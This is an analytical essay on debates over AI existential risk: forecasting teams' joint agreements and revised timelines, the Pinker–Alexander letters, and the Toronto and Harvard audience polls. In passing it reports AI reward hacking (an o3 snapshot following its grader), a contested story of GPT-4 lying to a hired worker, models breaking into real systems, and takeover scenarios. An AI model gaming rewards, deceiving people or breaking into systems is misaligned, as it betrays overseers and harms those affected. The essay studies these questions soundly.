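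The teams also disagree about how to treat a risk that nobody can measure. Kapoor and Narayanan call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, and they think probabilities for AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. It adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed the risk of a coronavirus pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. The asteroid example supports both arguments, because astronomers took a 2% risk seriously and responded by measuring it more carefully.

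### A workshop that failed to find a disagreement

The teams had begun talking within weeks of publishing. On 6 May 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, debated Kapoor at an event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible but thought a faster one much more likely. Both wanted companies to be more open about what their models can do, and governments to be better prepared for shocks such as sudden job losses.

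Their written exchanges went less well. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because such events depend so much on chance. The AI 2027 team replied that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human brains to the limit of what is possible. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that they had meant people with tools, including AI, who improve as the tools do, rather than unaided brains. They decided not to respond point by point because they expected to misunderstand the other team in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, in which people can ask stupid questions and edit the result before publishing it. They had taken part in eight to ten of these within a year.

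In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, attended a workshop at Georgetown's CSET. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a joint article based on his conversations there and elsewhere. Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo rewrote it several times until it represented all their views, and Asterisk published it on 12 November.

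This was a much looser experiment than the Forecasting Research Institute's. Nobody recorded the participants' forecasts beforehand, so we can't tell how much the talking changed their minds. Their surprise suggests that most of the agreement already existed and that they hadn't noticed it. The participants were also unusually friendly opponents, and the AI 2027 team had already called the other side "maybe 75% allies". But drafting a joint text has an advantage over a debate, because each side has to approve every sentence about its own view.

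### The eleven agreements

Five of the eleven points in Asterisk are mainly forecasts. "Saturate" here means that AI matches or beats human experts on an entire benchmark (a standard test of AI).

| Shared forecast | What still divided the teams |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | The AI 2027 authors think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build it in a laboratory alone |
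| Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon | How much a high score reveals about real work |
| AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Whether the failures will end within about ten years or last much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |

The other six points are mostly about policy. Both groups agree that alignment is unsolved, and that AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to employ people who understand the industry. They think the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn from using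 it. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, so governments should watch for one.

The teams could agree on some of these points without conceding much. An AI that can do everything top humans can do is abnormal almost by definition. The point about everyday tasks is worded so cautiously that hardly any outcome would contradict it. None of the authors would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. The policies also leave out a major dispute. In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan urged policymakers to reject non-proliferation, or efforts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. The AI 2027 authors favour limits on companies and treaties between countries. None of the eleven points covers whether anyone should slow AI development.

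Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but here too their expectations were very different. The AI 2027 authors said they agreed "only barely", and gave the dates by which they thought strong AGI was as likely as not to exist.

| Median date for strong AGI | In April 2025 | In November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
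| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

All three had moved their dates two to four years later because of recent events and improvements to their forecasting model. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no date but expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

### How the shared forecasts have done

The forecast about benchmarks has done well. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., April 2026) reported that AI had begun to saturate most major benchmarks. Progress in programming was faster than even specialists expected. In January the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. She admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already looked much too low in March. A new model had reached about 12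 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. METR's tests had become too easy to measure it precisely, so the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Both teams wrongly expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after that forecast, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Claude and Levent Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis. The teams also thought AI would be unable to work alone for long periods until strong AGI arrived, but by the summer of 2026 Anthropic's models were working alone for more than a day at a time. Both teams underestimated AI, so agreement between opponents does not guarantee accuracy and may only show that they were looking at the same evidence.

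AI has done worse in fields where, unlike in mathematics, a computer can't check the result. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that when Kapoor and a new group of colleagues had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

Everyday reliability is still uncertain. In an experiment by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in when the agent forgot where it had stored its login details, and the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The process cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was for building and submitting the app. The agent spent almost all the rest checking whether Apple had approved the app. This mix of ability and unreliability is close to what both teams had predicted.

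### Timelines that moved later, then earlier

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the story they had helped write. They found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% on a leading programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

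By then their dates had begun to move earlier again. Their usual milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone is easier to reach than strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

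*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a forecasting method simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If AI were making programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same method would give the spring of 2030. Much of the forecast therefore depends on how much AI speeds up programmers now, which people are bad at judging.

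In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening so soon below 4%, and the speedup put reality five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. These forecasters all now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which is close to strong AGI, will arrive before 2028. A year earlier, even Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030.

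Others have also become more worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who had criticised Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. Tadepalli largely accepts METR's findings but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. Sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that excels at everything, because the data it needs may exist only outside the laboratory. The findings provide no evidence about that step. This is a strong objection to the forecast about white-collar work, but a much weaker one to the forecast about AI research.

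*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the AI 2027 story with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that AI reliably completes there are more than 100 times shorter than the story implied. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the length of benchmark tasks, which doubles about every four months. At the benchmark rate, AI would close a gap of that size in a little over two years. If the slower growth continues, it will support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that benchmarks are a poor guide to work.

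### Two proposals and a missing measure

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, also published *AI 2040*. This is another detailed scenario, but the team presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. One reader objected that politicians are unlikely to accept the team's view of AI by 2028. The reader added that a government that did accept it might take over the companies, a possibility they could not find in the plan. After METR's report, the team became more urgent and called for the whole industry to pause or substantially slow its most advanced work, a step the eleven agreements had not addressed.

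On 10 November, the day Lifland and colleagues published their new dates, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. They sort views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics see only the power, while people who mainly want to protect existing jobs and institutions see only the obstacles. STABL is meant for people who take both seriously. For example, if clinical trials hold up new drugs, its founders want to ask how to make trials faster. They also think the most neglected defence against AI is society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm.

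They still hold their main thesis, that the pace of AI's impact will depend on how fast people and organisations change. But they now pay much more attention to recursive self-improvement, which they barely mentioned in 2025, and want to test for it directly. They had already acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

In the joint essay, the two teams said they were working together on metrics that would show which future was coming. They don't appear to have published any by early December 2026. The nearest substitute is CRUX, the project behind the App Store experiment, which gives AI a few long, messy real-world tasks and studies its performance in detail. Its 17 founding researchers have a range of expectations about AI, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*. CRUX plans to repeat its test of open-ended research regularly with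 newer models. If expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, Kapoor and Narayanan will lose some of their best current evidence that self-improvement is still far off. If reviewers keep rejecting the papers through 2027 while benchmark scores continue to rise, the AI 2027 team's new dates will look much too early.

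## The open letters of Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

The two forecasting teams drafted their joint essay in private, so they could clear up misunderstandings before anyone else read it. In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, had a much angrier exchange with Steven Pinker in public.

The risk of human extinction from AI was already in the news. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He expected future AI systems to be able to hack anything and acquire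 real power. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company was "trying its best".

Coxon had seen from the inside how carefully two leading companies work, so his warning is useful evidence about their conduct, but weaker evidence about how likely extinction is. Hubinger gave a number, but it was a personal estimate, and people who know the same models well give very different ones.

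### A challenge, a refusal and two long replies

On 20 September, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" enough and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Alexander offered to debate him anywhere, at any time. In another post, he accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles".

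Pinker refused six days later in his open letter. He wrote that formal debates turn a complex issue into a choice between two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which his side won. He liked the idea of betting, but on checkable predictions rather than an audience's vote. Pinker also apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

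Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on stage. Alexander answered Pinker's arguments anyway. Pinker replied on 23 November with a letter more than six times as long as his first.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

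Pinker's first objection was that intelligence consists of mechanisms that each suit some problems better than others and depend on observation for their knowledge of the world. He rejected the view that it is a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar objection in 2017, citing the "no free lunch" theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose someone sees three binary digits and has to guess the fourth. Any three digits can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any rule for guessing is right for exactly 8 of the 16 possible sequences. But if the world contains only 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010, the rule "continue the pattern" is right every time. MIRI's *A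 reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that the real world has such patterns. People can function even on the Moon, because learning from past experience still works there.

Pinker's version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the theorem. He had already argued for it in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published as *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. He accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a factor called *g*. But that pattern might not hold for other minds.

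Alexander's main answer was that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that this trend continue. He also cited evidence that mental abilities correlate in other animals and in AI models. Researchers have found something like *g* in rats. Reader, Hager and Laland found a similar pattern across primate species, and MacLean and colleagues extended the comparison to birds. The AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills.

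Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. MacLean and colleagues tested self-control with only two tasks, which measure much less than an IQ test does. The comparison between generations of AI is weak because newer models had more data and computing power. All their scores could have risen together even if the abilities were unrelated, just as height and vocabulary both increase as children grow. Models also acquired skills that nobody had specifically trained, which is better evidence that the abilities are connected.

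A real common factor can arise without a general mechanism, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose a mind consists of 100 small, independent mechanisms, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 25 mechanisms, so their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. With four such tests, a single statistical factor accounts for 62.5% of the variation in scores, although the mind has no general mechanism. Intelligence could therefore be a collection of mechanisms, as Pinker argues, and still rise as a whole, as Alexander argues, because a developer who improves most of the mechanisms will raise every score.

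The risk depends on what AI can do, so Alexander's simple answer is a better reply to this part of the argument than his studies of animals. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) similarly argues that avoiding the phrase "general intelligence" would hardly change the debate.

The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 does not answer the rest of Pinker's objection, that knowledge of the world requires observation. An AI can prove a theorem by thinking, but it can't find out by thinking alone whether a new drug is safe. Hanania, who published some of his emails with Pinker, had also argued in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. These limits could slow an AI considerably in the physical world, but they apply to people too. To be dangerous, an AI would only have to use the available evidence better than its human opponents, so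 Pinker makes superintelligence too easy to dismiss when he describes it as "perfect omniscience".

Alexander also used Pinker's earlier doubts about AI against him. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two trophies. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. The length of the tasks they can complete has since grown exponentially.

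This record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's predictions about what AI will be unable to do. It doesn't refute his account of intelligence, and someone who badly underestimates AI's abilities can still be right that it won't kill everyone.

Pinker kept to his position in November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism but deducts half a point because he needed fifty pages to say so.

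### Whether it would want power

Pinker has long thought that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to rule. He has mocked the idea that a clever tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". One reader of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, who counted two of Pinker's books among his favourites, was sad to see him argue this for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. The criticism is fair, because the theory concerns machines that seek power as a means to some other goal.

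According to Robbins, Alexander responded that AI can acquire goals its builders never intended, because it generalises wrongly from its training and finds shortcuts to reward. This answers the argument, and the late snapshot of o3 that followed its grader is a good example. But seeking a high score is very different from seeking control of the world, and Pinker could reply that nobody has yet caught an AI pursuing lasting power outside a scripted test.

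Pinker has also argued that an AI clever enough to take over would be too clever to misunderstand its instructions. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that grasping what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence. Today's language models do usually understand what people mean, unlike the literal-minded machines of old stories. But he can't rely fully on both this argument and his first one. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, an AI might be superb at designing viruses and poor at judging what its users would want.

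### Chips and electricity

AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity. According to Robbins, Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander, however, expects people to hand the work over to machines.

Pinker is right that an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. But in the ending of *AI 2027* that he quotes at the start of his November letter, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. His objection is therefore about when such an AI could do without people, which depends on how quickly robots can take over mines, power stations and chip factories. It is a strong reason to doubt extinction by 2030, but a much weaker one to doubt it by 2100.

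AI's dependence on people also protects them better from extinction than from losing control. Kings depended on peasants for food but still ruled them.

### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker cites two estimates by Alexander of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, one in five and, from 2023, one in three. Robbins puts Alexander's current range at 25% to 30%. Pinker observes that Alexander gives extinction higher odds than Marco Rubio has of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and he dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points".

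Pinker is careless about the dates. He writes that Alexander hasn't given any, then adds that *AI 2027* gave 2027, by then about six weeks away, as the most likely year. That was its most likely year for AGI. In the passage Pinker had just quoted, the killing happens in mid-2030.

Pinker took Rubio's odds from a prediction market, where traders lose money if they misjudge the odds and can study many earlier nominations. People who estimate the risk of extinction by AI have neither that incentive nor earlier cases to study. In surveys, a change of wording doubled researchers' median answer, which supports Pinker's suspicion that the numbers are unreliable. Alexander can point out that his worry is common among specialists. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly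 severe and permanent loss of power. But if each answer is partly a mood, the size of the survey doesn't make the results a measurement of the risk.

Pinker also complained, in an email reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that the worriers build long chains of abstract reasoning and add "one dubious assumption after another". If he is right, the final step should be very unlikely. But calling the risk "preposterous" is also an estimate, so he can't consistently hold both that nobody can estimate the risk and that it is close to zero.

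People deciding how much to spend on prevention need at least a rough figure. Gowers, for example, reasons that mathematicians who reduced the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. The figure doesn't have to be precise, since 20% and 33% would justify nearly the same effort, and giving a range may be more honest than giving a single number. But it does matter whether the risk is nearer to 20% or to one in a million, and the letters didn't bring Pinker and Alexander any closer on that question.

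Betting, which both men like, doesn't solve the problem. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. Even someone certain of doom should borrow from a bank instead if it offers a lower rate, because the bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. A useful bet has to be about an earlier event, as Pinker suggested, but the Forecasting Research Institute had already found that any one such event would do little to change people's minds about extinction.

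### Whether the warnings do harm

According to the subtitle of Pinker's September letter, AI's dangers are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". He had already argued in *Enlightenment Now* that false alarms can cause disasters. His examples were the nuclear arms race, driven by fear of a Soviet lead in missiles, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also worried that people who expect the end of the world will stop trying to improve it, and thought that few writers on technological risk had considered this.

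*A Detailed Critique of One Section* disputes the last claim and argues that many of these writers have thought deeply about the mental effects of imagining doomsday. It also examines Pinker's sources, one of which was a remark on a website called Ocean Optimism that a quarter of Australian children expect the world to end before they get older. The children were troubled about the state of the world, and the remark was about how adults talk to them about the environment, so it is very indirect evidence about warnings over AI.

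Pinker argues more broadly that life has been getting better for a long time and that gloomy people overlook this. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) replies that even if all of Pinker's evidence is right, the danger of a rare catastrophe could still have grown. Similarly, someone who drives to work faster every year without an accident arrives sooner but is in increasing danger.

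The evidence on whether warnings about AI do more good than harm is inconclusive. Three of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study lowered their risk estimates because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, which suggests that warnings can reduce the danger. But Cameron Tice and colleagues found that language models behaved worse after training on text about misaligned AI, so some warnings might make the problem slightly worse. The value of warnings also depends on how likely a disaster is, just as the value of an evacuation depends on how likely a flood is, and Pinker thinks nobody can estimate the odds of an AI disaster.

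### Shared policies and personal costs

Pinker and Alexander agree on more policy than their tone suggests. Robbins reports that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Their agreement about a ban has limits, however, because Alexander would accept superintelligence only if alignment research succeeded. Otherwise, he would ban it permanently but keep today's AI.

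Pinker and Alexander also favour rules that suit different dangers. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, even if it does a hundred times that much damage, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Alexander wants limits on computing power, which would restrict the most capable systems before they did any damage. Someone who considers extinction preposterous has little reason to accept the downsides of such limits.

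Neither man changed his position much. Alexander conceded that live debates don't help establish the truth and that AI progress will level off eventually. Pinker apologised for giving offence but withdrew none of his criticism.

Pinker and Alexander also argued in their letters about whether AI can suffer. Alexander pointed to a "pain vector", a pattern of activity inside a model that researchers associate with pain, and compared sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Pinker called concern for a machine's suffering "depraved". The question may matter a great deal, but a machine could be dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

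The letters also contained personal accusations. Pinker protested that he had never criticised Alexander by name, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't cover the remarks Alexander accused him of making or spreading. Saying that people fear AI because they are male is a comment about the people and doesn't address their idea. Alexander did something similar when he called Pinker's work dishonourable, since a dishonourable person can still make a correct argument. Alexander had imagined reading Pinker's words aloud and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence, and Pinker used the taunt as the heading of the first part of his November letter.

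On the other hand, a polite invitation might not have produced such a long reply. The challenge led two well-known writers to answer each other at length, which they had not done in years of disagreement. Robbins still thinks they wasted their readers' time, because the public saw "a frightened man and a calm man" and learned little about what divided them. On 27 November, four days after his long answer, Pinker went on a podcast to discuss where the estimates of extinction come from. Shermer (2026) interviewed him without an opponent in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

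## What debates do to their audiences: Toronto 2023 and Harvard 2026

Pinker objects that the outcome of a staged debate depends on who is in the audience. Organisers of two public events about AI risk polled the audience before and after. In Toronto in June 2023, two scientists argued on each side and the vote moved slightly towards the optimists. At Harvard in March 2026, a single advocate made the pessimists' case and the audience became more worried.

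### The vote in Toronto

The motion on 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

Von Wendt (2023) recounts in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 33% opposed it, while 92% said the debate might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. They first showed a result of 61% to 39% but later corrected it to 64% to 36%, which meant LeCun and Mitchell won on a swing of three points.

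Such a small swing could easily come from differences in who replied to the email. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but 40% of the motion's opponents replied and only 35% of its supporters did. The supporters who voted would then make up 23.45% of the audience (0.67 × 0.35) and the opponents who voted 13.2% (0.33 × 0.40), which makes the result 64% to 36%.

The organisers' own description is also misleading. Six days later, Munk Debates (2023) reported that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but three percentage points was the net change. The swing would be the same if 20% had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, although more than a third of the audience would have changed sides.

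A yes-or-no vote also hides changes in how large people think the risk is. *Munk Debate on AI*, a 2025 blog post, quotes Tegmark saying on stage, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk negligible. On Tegmark's reading of the motion, someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 5% during the debate should have voted yes both times.

### What people remembered of Tegmark, Bengio and LeCun

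Tegmark argued that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius". Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who reviewed the debate on the podcast MLST, complained that he gave no credible mechanism for AI to cause extinction. The complaint is only partly fair. In an interview for The Hub, recorded just before the debate, Tegmark had described three routes: an AI with the wrong goal, a person who uses AI to kill, and competition. In the third, companies with AI chief executives and armies with AI generals beat those without them, and people gradually hand over control. This explains how people might lose power, but not how they would then die.

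Bengio told LeCun that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem must believe there is a problem. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, explains their disagreement with an analogy to fire safety. Fires rarely spread through cities today, so an outside observer may think the danger is small, but a fire chief has to think about it constantly. In Byrnes's view, LeCun spoke like the observer and Bengio like the chief. Byrnes shares Bengio's concern but criticises him for nearly conceding that the risk matters only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away.

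Von Wendt first reported that Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote to correct him, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

LeCun compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines, which nobody could have worked out in 1930 because the engines didn't exist yet. He told The Hub that if people can't make superhuman AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". Von Wendt found this optimism almost ridiculous, while *Munk Debate on AI* defended LeCun's plan to build AI in small steps and test each one. LeCun also expected good people with powerful AI to stop bad people with powerful AI. Byrnes objected that this fails if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI that is good. LeCun bet that language models of the ChatGPT type would disappear within five years. That deadline is mid-2028, but the strongest AI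 systems are still language models.

### Melanie Mitchell's case

Mitchell was a more thorough sceptic than LeCun. According to Byrnes, LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years through research like his own, while Mitchell expected neither language models nor LeCun's research to produce dangerous AI in the foreseeable future. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) announced an earlier podcast debate in which she opposed Russell on a similar motion.

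Mitchell argues that babies learn by acting on the world and seeing what happens, and that a model trained passively on text misses much of what people learn this way because they never write it down. She told The Hub that AI systems also have no desires, and that people imagine otherwise because they project minds onto anything that talks to them.

Her example was a New York Times story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites, and had lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. A person had suggested hiring someone and typed everything in. Her correction is a good reason to ask how much help the AI had in any alarming story. It is less reassuring about newer models, which broke into real systems in the incidents of 2026 without anyone guiding each step.

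Like Pinker, Mitchell thought it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people in every way but without the common sense to understand their requests. Byrnes gives the usual reply, that understanding people is different from caring about them. His example is an intelligent sociopath who knows that murdering a friend is wrong but doesn't care.

Her argument from resilience is stronger, because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak. She considered misuse by bad actors the only plausible route to disaster, and thought they would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. She said complex societies are resilient as well as fragile. People have contained dangerous technologies before, and she expected governments to regulate AI too. The argument would be more convincing if she had explained why those layers would stop attackers whose AI was better than the defenders'.

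Mitchell wanted evidence rather than speculation. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, she compared restricting AI because of unfounded fears to halting vaccines for the same reason. Byrnes asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships approaching. Nobody would call the danger negligible, even though it couldn't be calculated from past data. The example shows that a risk can be serious without a tested model of it, but it doesn't answer Mitchell's main doubt, which was whether AI poses such a threat at all.

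Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as disinformation and bias drew the most comment. Byrnes pointed out that by this logic talk of climate change distracts people from obesity. He added that the claim assumes the motion is false, because a 10% chance of AI killing everyone would deserve attention even if other problems got less. One reader objected that public attention is limited and people have to set priorities. Byrnes agreed, but doubted that Mitchell was trying to rank problems by importance.

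Hoes and Gilardi have since tested part of the claim. In their study, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people exposed to stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence that such stories don't distract individuals from present harms. Governments and foundations, which the study didn't test, are different because they have fixed budgets and a limited number of experts.

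Mitchell added that it is "great marketing" for a company to call its AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the rise in both investment and fear.

Von Wendt suspects that Mitchell helped her side by making LeCun look moderate. This is a guess, but the vote is hard to interpret because the two made different arguments. LeCun thought people would make superhuman AI safe, and Mitchell thought it was too far off to matter, so a vote against the motion could mean agreement with either of them.

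### The survey at Harvard

The Harvard organisers asked for probabilities and matched each person's answers from before and after the event, which makes their results much easier to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an evening on 11 March 2026 about the book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". Nate Soares summarised the book's argument in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

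About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean, calculated from band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

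| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before and moved up.

Newcomers probably moved most because more of what they heard was new. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's objections, but only two experts moved. If each was equally likely to move up or down, there was a one-in-four chance that both would move down.

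Another study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also found that experts are hard to persuade. It randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their views before and after. The readers became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 of the experts continued past the reading, about 22 per article, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

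At Harvard, chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall rise. Kestin and Soares compare two hypotheses about the 35 people who moved. On one, each was as likely to go down as up. On the other, the probability of moving up was 29/35, exactly the share observed. The data are more likely on the second hypothesis by a factor of

(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734

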